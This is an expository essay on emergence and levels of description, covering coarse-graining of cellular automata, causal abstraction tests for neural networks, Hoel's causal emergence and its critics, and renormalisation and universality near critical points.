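One example is a row of cells in which a cell is on at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are on now. We can describe the same row at a macro level by grouping the cells into blocks of two and treating two micro steps as one macro step. After two micro steps, a cell is on only if it and the two nearest cells on each side were on at the start. If we number the cells in three neighbouring blocks from 1 to 6, the middle block is cells 3 and 4. Cell 3 is on after the macro step only if cells 1 to 5 were on at the start, and cell 4 only if cells 2 to 6 were.

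Suppose we call a block "on" when both its cells are on. The middle block will then be on only if all six cells were on, which means all three blocks were on. The blocks therefore follow an exact macro law, and it is the same rule as the cells follow: a block is on at the next macro step only if it and both its neighbours are on now.

Suppose instead that we call a block "on" when at least one of its cells is on. The table compares the two coarse-grainings for four starting arrangements.

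| Three blocks at the start | Middle block two steps later | If "on" means both cells | If "on" means at least one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 11 11 | 11 | on, on, on → on | on, on, on → on |
| 11 11 10 | 10 | on, on, off → off | on, on, on → on |
| 11 11 01 | 00 | on, on, off → off | on, on, on → off |
| 10 10 10 | 00 | off, off, off → off | on, on, on → off |

In the last column, three "on" blocks sometimes lead to "on" and sometimes to "off". A row of only 11 blocks and a row of only 10 blocks both appear as all "on" at the macro level, but the first never changes and the second turns all "off" after one step. The coarse-graining discards information that the next macro state depends on, so no macro law could work.

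Counting the cells that are on in each block doesn't work either. The second and third rows of the table both have counts of 2, 2 and 1, but the middle block ends up with one cell on in one case and none in the other.

Counting does work for a different automaton, a simple model of traffic in which an "on" cell is a car and each car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, show that the number of cars in each block of two cells follows an exact law. Over two micro steps, one car passes from a block to the next if the first block contains a car and the second isn't full, wherever the cars are within the blocks. Blocks with no cars are empty road, blocks with one are mostly moving traffic, and blocks with two are jams. Since counting works for this automaton but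 not for the earlier one, we can't tell whether a coarse-graining is good without knowing the micro law.

### A survey of 256 automata

Both examples are elementary automata, which are single rows of on-off cells, each affected only by itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible arrangements, and a rule gives an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255. The rule in the table is rule 128, and the traffic model is rule 184.

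Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary cellular automata and succeeded with 240. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions of them that swap left with right, on with off, or both. They suspected that their computers were too slow to find a coarse-graining for these rules, but they could not rule out that none exists.

The search is slow because the number of candidates grows rapidly with block size. There are 14 ways to sort blocks of two cells into "on" and "off", leaving out the two that put every block in the same class. There are 65,534 ways for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, found a way to search blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. Their program builds a coarse-graining one block pattern at a time and abandons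 it as soon as the choices so far fail the agreement test. It found 56 new cases of one elementary rule coarse-graining to another, all with blocks of five or six cells. The same 16 rules still had no known coarse-graining, and Song and Grochow knew of no general method for proving that a rule has none at any block size.

The test is harder to pass than a success rate of 240 out of 256 might suggest, because the elementary rules are unusually easy to coarse-grain. With blocks of two, Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarse-grain about a third of them to a two-state automaton. Each block of two has four possible states, so they also tried random rules for cells with four states, and only about one in 16 million passed. They suggest that the elementary rules pass so much more often because the behaviour of their blocks comes from a very short rule and so has a lot of structure.

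Some of the successes are largely uninformative, however. Rule 110 can perform any computation and is computationally irreducible in Wolfram's sense, yet it has an exact and completely predictable coarse-graining. The pattern 01010 can't arise under rule 110, so it can appear only at the start. If we call a block of five cells "on" when it shows 01010 and "off" otherwise, the macro law is that every block is off from the first macro step onwards. This law is true, but it doesn't help explain what rule 110 does.

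Rule 146 is a better example. A cell comes on if all three cells in its neighbourhood are on, or if the only one on is its left or right neighbour. The patterns this produces look random. But three cells in a row can be on only if five in a row were on one step earlier, and so nine in a row three steps earlier. If we group the cells into blocks of three, call a block "on" when all its cells are on, and look at every third step, the blocks follow rule 128 exactly.

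In this case, the coarse-graining discards details that strongly affect individual cells. When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a detail inside an "off" block, the effects on individual cells spread without limit but never changed which blocks were on. They also found a much finer coarse-graining of rule 146, with blocks of six, that merges only a few patterns, and the differences between those patterns die out after a few steps. A macro law can therefore be exact either because the discarded details soon stop having any effect or because they continue to affect only things the macro description leaves out.

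In an earlier paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton that is irreducible but has a macro law with more content than the one for rule 110. Each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, so the digits alone form a simple, predictable system. The example is artificial, since the letters and digits never affect each other, but it proves that a system with an irreducible micro law can have a predictable, nontrivial macro law.

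### List's system of levels

The agreement test compares two levels. List's *Levels* (2019) sets out a more general framework for any number of levels. A system of levels consists of the levels and the supervenience maps between them. These maps must meet three conditions. First, if the system includes a map from physics to chemistry and one from chemistry to biology, it also includes the combined map from physics to biology. Second, every level has a map to itself that changes nothing. Third, there is at most one map from any level to any other.

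Because of the last condition, different routes between the same two levels must give the same result. For example, we can work out whether the total of two dice is odd or even by adding the numbers or by counting how many dice show odd numbers. Both routes give the same answer because the total is odd exactly when one die is odd and the other is even.

The same example shows that levels don't always form a single order. A total of 8 could come from two even dice (4 and 4) or two odd ones (3 and 5), so the total doesn't determine the number of odd dice, and the number of odd dice doesn't determine the total either. Both are higher-level than the full description of the throw and lower-level than whether the total is odd or even, but neither is higher than the other.

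Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz (2019), in *Extending List's Levels*, prove List's claim that supervenience doesn't guarantee a translation for every macro sentence. We can restate their proof using an infinite row of cells and a language that can mention only particular cells, as in "cell 12 is off", and join such statements with "and", "or" and "not". The macro fact that every cell is off supervenes on the states of the cells, but no sentence in this language is equivalent to it, because a finite sentence must leave out some cell. Starting with every cell off, switching that cell on would make the macro claim false without changing the sentence's truth value.

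Adding the word "every" to the language closes this particular gap. Dewar and colleagues prove a more general result for first-order logic, which includes words like "every" and "some". If the two levels agree wherever their vocabularies overlap, and some joint theory is true in exactly the possible combinations of micro and macro facts, then every macro sentence has a micro translation. They admit that the second assumption is fairly strong. For psychology and physics, it would require a set of sentences that rules out every impossible combination of mental and physical facts and no possible ones. Even then, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and that translation could be far too complicated to explain anything.

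List's maps assign a higher-level possibility to every lower-level one, but the chemistry of Venus's atmosphere presumably fixes no biological facts beyond the absence of life. Dewar and colleagues therefore allow partial maps, which leave some lower-level possibilities without a higher-level counterpart. They also correct List's claim that we can always construct a lowest level mathematically if a system lacks one. His method fails, for example, when a system contains just two levels and neither supervenes on the other.

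### Chance at the macro level

In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (2022), List names the distinction between determinism and indeterminism as one of the framework's applications. The failed coarse-graining of rule 128 illustrates how an indeterministic macro level can supervene on a deterministic micro level. Each arrangement of cells has exactly one successor. But if a block counts as "on" when at least one of its cells is on, the middle of three "on" blocks can be either on or off at the next step.

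A person who could see the cells would know what comes next, so someone could object that this is only ignorance about the cells. But we could not predict what comes next from even a complete description of which blocks are on at that moment.

A law that gives chances based only on which blocks are on can't replace the missing macro law, because the chances also depend on how long the automaton has been running. Suppose that 01, 10 and 11 are equally common among the "on" blocks at the start, and that each block is independent of the others. Three neighbouring "on" blocks then have 27 equally likely arrangements, of which three leave the middle block on, so its chance of staying on is 1 in 9. After two micro steps, every gap between "on" cells is at least five cells wide, so three "on" blocks in a row can contain an "off" cell only at the outer ends. The middle block's chance of staying on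 through the next macro step is now 3 in 4.

### Agreement under interventions

Two models can make the same predictions about a system left alone but differ about what causes what. When the air pressure drops, a barometer falls and a storm often follows. A model in which the falling barometer causes the storm could predict the weather as well as one in which the pressure causes both, but it would wrongly predict that pushing the needle down by hand makes a storm more likely. We also use interventions like this to test causal explanations, so a macro model meant to explain a system should predict their effects correctly too.

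For automata, the agreement test already covers many interventions. It applies to every arrangement of cells, so if someone resets a block between macro steps, the result is another arrangement to which the macro law applies. In other systems, we have to test interventions separately, and the theory of causal abstraction, developed by Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and Beckers and Halpern (2019) among others, provides a way to do this.

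Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as follows. Let L be the micro model and H the macro model. The map τ translates micro states into macro states, as c did before, and a second map, ω, translates micro interventions into macro ones. Then, for every micro intervention i that ω covers:

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

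We can intervene on the micro model, run it, and translate the result into macro terms. We can also translate the intervention first and then run the macro model. If the two results always match, the translation is called exact.

The savings accounts show what can go wrong. Suppose an aunt adds £10 to the couple's total. If both accounts pay 5 per cent, the gift is worth £10.50 after a year, whichever account she pays it into. If they pay 2 and 8 per cent, it is worth £10.20 or £10.80, depending on the account. When the rates differ, adding £10 to the total has no single effect, so the total isn't a suitable variable for a causal model of their savings.

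*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exactness does not identify which part of the micro model corresponds to each macro variable. A stricter condition, constructive abstraction, does so by requiring us to sort the micro variables into separate groups, one for each macro variable, so that the values in each group determine the value of its macro variable. Some micro variables may be left over.

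Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One possible method is to check the first pair, check the second pair, and compare the results. To find out whether a system uses this method, we could show it a pair of diamonds and a second pair made up of a smiling face and a frowning face. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer should be no. We then set the parts of the system that supposedly record the result for the first pair to the state they would be in if that pair hadn't matched. If the system uses this method, its answer should change to yes, even though the first pair is still two diamonds.

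### If any translation is allowed

The agreement test is too easy to pass if we allow any translation between the two descriptions. A stone warming in the sun passes through a long series of physical states, never repeating one. We could label the first state with the opening position of the R-pentomino, the second with the position one step later, and so on. The stone's states would then match the Game of Life for all 1,103 steps. But we would have to run the game ourselves to write the labels, so the stone would do none of the computing. Hilary Putnam and John Searle used arguments of this kind to show that, on a loose enough definition of computation, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation.

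Interventions seem to solve this problem. If we switched on one more cell in the Game of Life, the game would go differently, but we can't work out from the labels what to change in the stone to get the same effect. Chalmers therefore required that the separate parts of a computation correspond to separate parts of the physical system, and that the causal relations between the parts match.

Artificial neural networks are a good test of this reply, because researchers can set any part of them to any value. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, even under interventions, if we may translate the network's internal states in any reversible way, however complicated. The proof assumes, roughly, that the network is large enough, that no layer loses information about the input,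 and that every layer can still lead to every output. They also tested language models on naming the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. With a flexible enough translation, a simple algorithm matched the models perfectly under interventions, even when the models had random connections and couldn't do the task. But the match broke down when the test sentences contained names that had not been used to find the translation.

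Allowing only simple translations may not be enough to rule out false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one unit to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman and has no effect on anything else. A simple translation can combine this unit with the part of the model that chooses between "is" and "are". Interventions on the combination would make it look as if the model used gender to decide whether a verb should be plural. They found similar false matches in real models, and conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary for an account of a system to be faithful, but not sufficient.

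Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a system carries out an algorithm even if the translation is very strange, because the translation would still tell us, in principle, how to control the system. But they don't think every such claim explains much. We usually want an explanation to tell us what a system will do in cases we haven't tried. If we think a child compares shapes and faces by checking each pair and comparing the results, we should expect her to manage with arrows pointing up and down as well. If someone has to rework the translation for each new kind of object, it gives us no reason to expect this.

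This seems to be the right standard for the stone and for the language models with random connections, since in both cases the translation immediately failed on new cases or did not cover them. A more complicated translation may fit more cases, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a better fit justifies, so the choice still requires judgement. Rule 128 avoids this problem because the same short definition of "on" applies to every block and three neighbouring blocks have only 64 possible arrangements. Checking all 64 shows that no new case will break the macro law.

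## Can a higher-level description carry more causal information than the one below it?

A macro law that passes the agreement test never contradicts the micro law, though coarse-graining discards detail. In a 2013 paper, the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued that a macro description can still carry more causal information than the micro description that fixes it. They proposed a measure of how strongly a system's states determine what comes next, and found simple systems in which the macro description scores higher. They call this causal emergence. Hoel's dissertation, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), includes the paper as its first chapter.

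Their measure is effective information. We set the system to each of its states equally often, let it take one step, and see where it ends up. Effective information is the number of bits that the next state gives us, on average, about which state we set. It is the same mutual information that Gebharter and Eronen use, with the added rule that we set every state equally often:

EI = H(next state) − H(next state | state we set)

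The first term is our uncertainty about the next state before we know which state somebody set, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once we know.

Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves at random to state 1, 2 or 3. From state 4, it stays there. If we set each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time, so the first term is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Knowing that we set state 4 leaves no uncertainty about the next state, while knowing that we set any other state leaves three equally likely outcomes, which is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The second term is the average of these uncertainties, ¾ × 1.58, or 1.19 bits. Subtracting it from the first gives an effective information of 0.81 bits.

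If we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a macro state A and call state 4 B, then A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If we set A and B equally often, we can tell from the next state which one we set. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits more than for the micro description.

### Determinism and degeneracy

A system can have low effective information for two reasons. Its states may lead to unpredictable results, or different states may lead to the same result. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi measure these separately. For a system with n states:

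- determinism = 1 − H(next state | state we set) / log₂ n
- degeneracy = 1 − H(next state) / log₂ n
- EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Determinism is 1 if each state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every state is equally likely to come next. Degeneracy is 0 if all states come next equally often overall, and 1 if the same state always comes next.

In the example, the four micro states have a determinism of 0.41 and a degeneracy of 0, which gives 0.41 × 2 = 0.81 bits. The two macro states have a determinism of 1 and a degeneracy of 0, which gives 1 × 1 = 1 bit. Merging states reduces log₂ n, so a macro description can carry more causal information only if it removes enough randomness or degeneracy to offset that reduction.

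A higher-level description can carry more causal information even when the lower level has no randomness. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a system of eight states in which the first seven all lead to state 1 and the eighth leads to itself. Its determinism is 1, but its degeneracy is 0.82, so it has only 0.54 bits of effective information. Merging the first seven states into one raises the effective information to 1 bit.

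The 2013 paper reports larger gains. In one example, nine noisy elements behave a little like neurons, each responding to bursts of activity that last two time steps. The micro description has 0.59 bits of causal information, while a description that groups the elements into threes and the time steps into pairs has 3.51 bits.

### Setting the states equally often

Aaronson objects that the gain comes from changing the experiment. Setting A and B equally often means setting state 4 half the time and each of the other three states a sixth of the time. The micro calculation used a quarter for each. If we use the same weights at both levels, the four-state system gives these results:

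| How often we set states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | How often we set A and B | Micro information | Macro information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two levels have the same value in each row. Causal emergence appears only if we compare the micro value in the first row with the macro value in the second. With matching weights, no macro description of any system can have more information than the micro one, just as we could never learn more about Sophie's pecking from the colour of her chip than from its exact shade.

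Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi had acknowledged that their macro calculation changes the micro weights. They thought each level should be tested by giving its own alternatives equal weight. Hoel defends this in *A primer on causal emergence*, a post in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, with the example of a light switch. Suppose the bulb comes on 80 per cent of the time when the switch is up and never when it is down. An experimenter would set the switch up half the time and down half the time, and would find 0.61 bits of information. If the macro weights had to follow from equal micro weights, she would first need to know how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and how many as "down".

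This is a good defence of the macro value. The effect of a switch on a bulb shouldn't depend on a count of atoms, and 0.61 bits is a sensible answer. But the defence doesn't justify comparing that value with one from a different experiment. Whenever the experimenter moves the switch, she also puts its atoms into some arrangement, and a complete record of those arrangements would contain at least 0.61 bits about the bulb. Hoel replies that using macro weights at the micro level treats the micro level as if it were a macro one. Yet in the second row of the table, the micro description still distinguishes all four states, and only how often we set each one has changed.

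Engineers define the capacity of a communication channel as the most information it can carry under any choice of how often each input is used. The four-state system has a capacity of 1 bit. A sender who uses all four states equally often wastes part of that capacity, but one who uses only A and B does not. Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) compares macro descriptions to error-correcting codes for this reason. A macro description can show us a better way to use the micro system's capacity, but it can't exceed that capacity.

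### Merging states that behave differently

States 1, 2 and 3 all behave in the same way, so merging them loses nothing that affects whether A or B comes next. The original measure can also favour merging states that behave differently. Suppose state 3 instead moves at random to any of the four states. The micro description then has 0.69 bits, and merging states 1, 2 and 3 still raises this to 0.79 bits. But "set the system to A" is now ambiguous, because B can't come next if we choose state 1 or 2, but comes next a quarter of the time if we choose state 3. The macro description gives the average chance of B, 1 in 12, which isn't the chance for any of the three states.

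Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, criticise Hoel's theory for allowing ambiguous interventions of this type. The savings accounts with different interest rates had the same problem. Hoel defines an intervention on A as an average over A's micro states, which produces a definite number but hides the ambiguity.

They also object that the order of calculation can matter. Suppose state 3 instead moves at random to 1, 2 or 4. Averaging over A gives a 1 in 9 chance of reaching B in one step, and applying this macro law twice gives a 21 per cent chance of reaching B within two. Following the micro states for two steps and averaging only at the end gives 18.5 per cent. The first method is wrong because it treats states 1, 2 and 3 as equally common after one step, when state 3 has become rarer.

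### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel writes in *Now published* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws". He presented a new version in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel 2025), which the journal *Patterns* published in January 2026 as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel 2026). The new version keeps only macro descriptions whose predictions match the micro predictions from every starting state over five steps, which excludes both of the ambiguous mergers above. It also drops the factor log₂ n, so the score is determinism minus degeneracy.

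The new score detects emergence in cases that the old one missed. Suppose a system has eight states in two groups of four, and it moves at random among the states of the group it starts in. The micro and macro descriptions both have 1 bit of effective information, so there is no emergence under the 2013 theory. The new score rises from 1/3 for the micro description to 1 for the macro description.

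Hoel also says that the new version doesn't depend on setting states equally often, and gives an example where the macro score is higher even though the macro weights follow from the micro ones. The same happens in the four-state system with weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, where the micro score is 0.5 and the macro score is 1. But both descriptions carry 1 bit. The micro score is lower only because four states could carry up to 2 bits, while two states could carry at most 1. The revision therefore meets Aaronson's demand for matching weights by changing what it measures. Like Gebharter and Eronen's proportionality, the new score falls when a description includes distinctions that make no difference.

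Dropping log₂ n removes a distinction that Hoel had praised effective information for making in his reply to Aaronson. Effective information is 1 bit for an on-off switch and 8 bits for a dial with 256 settings that each produce a different brightness, but the new score is 1 for both.

The new theory also divides the score among levels. If we merge states 1 and 2 of the four-state system and then add state 3, the score rises from 0.41 to 0.58 to 1, so the micro level contributes 0.41, the intermediate level 0.17 and the macro level 0.42. It is hard to see what the intermediate level contributes causally, because state 3 behaves exactly like states 1 and 2 and there is no reason to leave it out of the merge. The 0.17 seems to measure how much useless detail the first merge removes.

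*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the calculation from one sequence of mergers to every possible way of grouping the states. Four states have 15 groupings and eight have 4,140. Each grouping gets credit only for the amount by which its score exceeds the best score among the finer groupings it contains, and most get none. In a six-state system whose micro score is 0.63, for example, one grouping into three pairs scores 0.84, while another grouping into three macro states scores 0.13. The method can therefore identify the few useful groupings. In the four-state system, however, it would credit three intermediate levels with 0.17 each, one for each pair we could merge first.

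Hoel has another reply to the charge that the result depends on one peculiar measure. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, tested more than a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and genetics, and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. *Consilience in Causation* reports that the finding didn't depend on how often the experimenter sets each state. These results are less independent than they sound, because Comolatti and Hoel prove that the measures share a few basic ingredients, chiefly how sufficient and how necessary a cause is for its effect. If merging states increases both, we should expect any measure built from them to increase too.

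### Observed behaviour and closed levels

Fernando Rosas and colleagues have taken a different approach using information decomposition, which separates the information that parts carry individually from the information they carry only together. For example, we can't tell from either of two fair dice alone whether their total is odd, but we can from both. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) reviews this approach.

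Hoel objects that the approach of Rosas and colleagues relies on how often a system's states occur. Imagine a ring of devices that each copy the state of the one before. If the ring always starts in the same state, observing it gives us no information, because nothing ever varies. Yet each device still controls the next, as we would discover by intervening. A peer reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee's paper suggested that the two approaches suit different questions. Hoel's measure describes what a mechanism would do under every input, while the approach of Rosas and colleagues describes what a system does in its ordinary activity. This seems right, and it means the two can give different results for the same system and both be correct.

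In 2024, Rosas and colleagues studied macro levels that are closed, meaning that we can describe how they develop without referring to the level below. Software is their main example. The macro description of the four-state system is also closed. Hoel replies that closure shows only that a macro description is valid, not that it contributes anything. If we merge all four states into one, the law that this state always follows itself is exact and closed but empty. Closure therefore has to be combined with some test of content, though not necessarily Hoel's.

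According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later versions of the theory require macro states to have high effective information and also to predict micro states to a chosen accuracy. The accuracy requirement prevents a description from scoring well just by discarding nearly everything. But someone who knows only that the four-state system is in A can guess the exact state just one time in three, so a strict version of the requirement would rule out the merger that made causal emergence look plausible. How much accuracy to require depends on what the description is for.

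### From information to causes

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi accepted the principle behind Kim's exclusion argument, that causes at two levels can't both produce the same effect, but they used their measure, effective information, to reverse his conclusion. They argued that if effective information is highest at a macro level, the macro causes exclude the micro ones.

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst disputes this in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020) and returns to the subject in *Causal emergence from effective information: Neither causal nor emergent?* (2021). He points out that every intervention on a macro state is also an intervention on the micro states beneath it. When merging states raises the measure, only our description has changed. Dewhurst accepts that the measure can identify systems we can predict and control more reliably in macro terms, but regards this as a gain in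 explanation, not evidence of a new causal power.

The dependence on weights supports him. If macro causes excluded micro causes whenever they scored higher, state 1 would lose its power to affect what comes next when we compare evenly weighted levels, but keep it when we use matching weights. A cause's power surely can't depend on how often we choose to test it. Hoel's revised theory no longer has this consequence, because macro levels add to the micro level's contribution without replacing it.

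A more modest claim still holds. If the system was in state 1 and A came next, being in A was a difference-maker in List and Menzies's sense, but being in state 1 was not, because states 2 and 3 also lead to A. Hoel makes the same point about a thermostat that reads 20°C, which would have given the same reading if the particles in the room had been arranged in many other ways. The calculation can find such causes in systems too large for us to spot them by eye. It can't show that A caused state 2 to come next rather than state 3, because that outcome was random and nothing at either level explains it.

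The Intrinsic Perspective describes causal emergence as neither strong nor weak. It isn't strong, because the micro probabilities fix all the macro ones. Whether it occurs also depends on how complete the micro description is. If every micro state has exactly one successor and no two micro states share a successor, determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0, so no macro description can score higher. A macro description of the Game of Life could score higher because different states can share a successor. For example, a single living cell anywhere on an empty grid leads to the same empty grid. No macro description can score higher for an isolated system that obeys Newton's laws, because the system's present state fixes both its past and its future.

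Hoel answers that such perfect micro descriptions would have to cover the whole universe, leaving nobody outside to intervene. The models scientists use are smaller and contain uncertainty. For instance, a neuron may fire reliably in response to a signal even though its exchange of ions is unpredictable, partly because molecules move randomly. But if the uncertainty comes from molecules the model leaves out, a larger model that included them would reduce or remove the higher level's gain in causal information, although the neuron would fire exactly as before.

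## Why do most microscopic details make no difference?

A neuron can fire reliably even though its molecules move at random, because so many molecules take part that their individual movements largely cancel out. Other usable macro laws also need an explanation, because supervenience doesn't guarantee them, as the example of savings accounts with different interest rates showed.

### Averaging over many parts

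Someone who tosses 100 fair coins should expect 50 heads, give or take 5, so the typical fluctuation is 10 per cent of the average. With 10,000 coins, she should expect 5,000 heads, give or take 50, which is only 1 per cent of the average.

In general, suppose that each of N independent parts contributes an amount that averages μ and typically differs from μ by σ, its standard deviation. The total averages Nμ, but its standard deviation is only √N × σ, because parts that contribute too much partly cancel those that contribute too little. Therefore:

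relative fluctuation = (√N × σ) / (N × μ) = (σ/μ) × 1/√N

If we count heads as 1 and tails as 0, σ and μ are both 1/2, so the relative fluctuation for coins is exactly 1/√N.

About 0.4 litres of air contains 10²² molecules. For that many molecules, the relative fluctuation, 1/√N, is 10⁻¹¹, or one part in 100 billion, which no ordinary thermometer could detect. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) uses this rule to show where the concept of temperature applies. The temperature of a gas measures its molecules' average kinetic energy, so it barely fluctuates in a roomful of air. For 100 molecules, it would fluctuate by roughly 10 per cent and be much less useful to know.

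Pressure also depends on an average. Imagine a molecule of mass m bouncing back and forth in a box of length L, with speed v towards the end wall. It hits that wall once every 2L/v seconds and transfers momentum 2mv each time, so it exerts an average force of mv²/L. If we add up the forces from N molecules and divide by the area of the wall, the pressure p in a box of volume V is N/V times the average of mv². That average equals kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant, so:

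pV = NkT

The individual speeds have disappeared from the equation. Anyone who knows the temperature, the pressure and the number of molecules can calculate the volume.

Collisions help explain why so few quantities are enough. They soon erase any record of which molecules were fast, but they only pass energy around, so the total doesn't change. Kadanoff (*Theories of Matter*, 2010) notes that the few quantities we need to describe a material in equilibrium correspond to the ones that stay constant.

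The 1/√N rule depends on the parts being independent. If someone glued the 100 coins together so that they always landed the same way up, each toss would give either no heads or 100, and the fluctuation would be as large as the average.

### Fluids and magnets at the critical point

Molecules behave almost like glued coins when a fluid is near its critical point. If we heat water in a strong sealed vessel, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour above it becomes denser. The two become identical at water's critical point, which is at 374°C and more than 200 times atmospheric pressure. Carbon dioxide reaches its critical point at 31°C.

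*Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) describes how, near the critical point, a vessel of fluid contains droplets of liquid inside bubbles of vapour inside larger droplets. Molecules that are far apart can belong to the same droplet, so they no longer behave independently. Fluids with very different chemistry still behave almost identically near this point, although we might expect differences between molecules to matter more here than anywhere else.

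In 1945, the chemist E. A. Guggenheim compared data on several fluids, including neon, oxygen and methane. (Batterman counts eight fluids and Kadanoff seven.) Guggenheim divided each fluid's temperature and density by their values at its critical point, and the measurements all fell on one curve. *Law of corresponding states*, a university lecture note, gives his formula for the gap between the density of the liquid and that of the vapour:

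(ρ_liquid − ρ_vapour) / ρ_critical ≈ 7/2 × (1 − T/T_critical)^(1/3)

The gap between the liquid and gas densities is about 75 per cent of the critical density when the absolute temperature is 1 per cent below its critical value, and 35 per cent when it is 0.1 per cent below.

The exponent, which physicists call β, is close to 1/3. An older theory, dating back to Johannes van der Waals, predicts 1/2. On that theory, the gap would shrink by a factor of 3.2 between those two temperatures, rather than the 2.2 given by Guggenheim's formula. The older theory treats each molecule as if it responded only to the average of the others, so it leaves out the fluctuations that dominate near the critical point.

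The modern calculated value of the exponent is about 0.325. *Long-range correlations in the statistical theory of critical fluid* (2019) points out that measurements for several fluids lie between 0.34 and 0.36, and defends a rival value of 3/8. The usual reply is that the simple power law holds exactly only very close to the critical point, where measurement is difficult. The measurements clearly rule out 1/2, but they don't establish on their own that these fluids all share exactly the same exponent.

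Some magnets follow the same law. When a magnet cools below its own critical temperature, its magnetisation grows in proportion to (1 − T/T_critical)^β. If the magnet's atoms can point only up or down along one axis, theory gives the same β as for fluids.

### How renormalisation works

Physicists explain this agreement with a method called renormalisation, which Kenneth Wilson developed into a full theory around 1970. Kadanoff had worked out an earlier version for a grid of atoms that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. The procedure for a flat grid is as follows:

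1. Divide the grid into blocks of three by three atoms.
2. Replace each block with a single "block atom" that points the way most of its nine atoms do.
3. Work out what forces between block atoms would produce the same large-scale behaviour as the original forces.
4. Treat the block atoms as a new grid, and repeat.

A grid of 81 atoms becomes a grid of 9 block atoms, then a single block atom. The coarse-grainings of cellular automata used a similar grouping to find one macro law that matched the micro law, but here we want to know how the forces change from one round of grouping to the next.

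Near the critical point, if each round makes the blocks ℓ times wider, it multiplies the strength of each contribution to the forces by ℓ^y, where y depends on the type of contribution. Physicists call a contribution irrelevant if y is negative, because it shrinks with every round. Suppose that ℓ is 3, and that one magnet has an extra force between second-nearest neighbours for which y is −1. This force falls to a third of its original strength after one round, a ninth after two, and less than a fifty-thousandth after ten. Each block is then about 59,000 atoms wide, or only around a hundredth of a millimetre.

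A contribution with a positive y grows instead. This magnet has two such contributions, the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of any outside magnetic field. If an experimenter sets both to zero, nearly everything that distinguishes one magnet from another shrinks toward zero as we look at larger scales. Materials that become alike in this way belong to the same universality class.

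The number of dimensions still matters at large scales, and so does the symmetry of the material, meaning the set of directions that are equivalent for its atoms. Kadanoff explains that magnets whose atoms can point anywhere in a plane belong to the same class as superfluid helium, and to a different class from magnets whose atoms can point only up or down. Ordinary fluids belong with the up-or-down magnets because each region of a fluid also has two opposite options. It can be denser or less dense than the critical density.

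We can calculate β from the two contributions that grow. If y_t is the exponent for temperature, y_h the exponent for the outside field and d the number of dimensions:

β = (d − y_h) / y_t

For a flat grid, y_t is 1 and y_h is 15/8, so β is (2 − 15/8)/1, or 1/8. C. N. Yang had already found this value without renormalisation by calculating the flat model's magnetisation, after Lars Onsager solved the model exactly.

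The philosopher Alexander Franklin, in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, argues that the version with blocks doesn't adequately explain universality, and that we need a version that treats the material as a continuous field. In either version, some details matter. The forces between molecules determine the temperature of the critical point, which is 374°C for water and 31°C for carbon dioxide, even though they don't affect the exponent.

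### Does the explanation come from below?

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that people who knew those laws could reconstruct the world from them. "Psychology is not applied biology," he wrote, "nor is biology applied chemistry." He thought scientists need new concepts and laws at each level, and that finding them takes as much creativity as it did at the level below.

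One of Anderson's examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogen atoms. The laws of physics don't favour either way up, and the molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts a tenth as often. Nobody has seen phosphorus trifluoride invert, and a sugar molecule keeps the same handedness indefinitely. The same symmetrical laws apply to all four molecules, but for the larger ones we can ignore the symmetry and treat the shape as fixed. He calls this broken symmetry.

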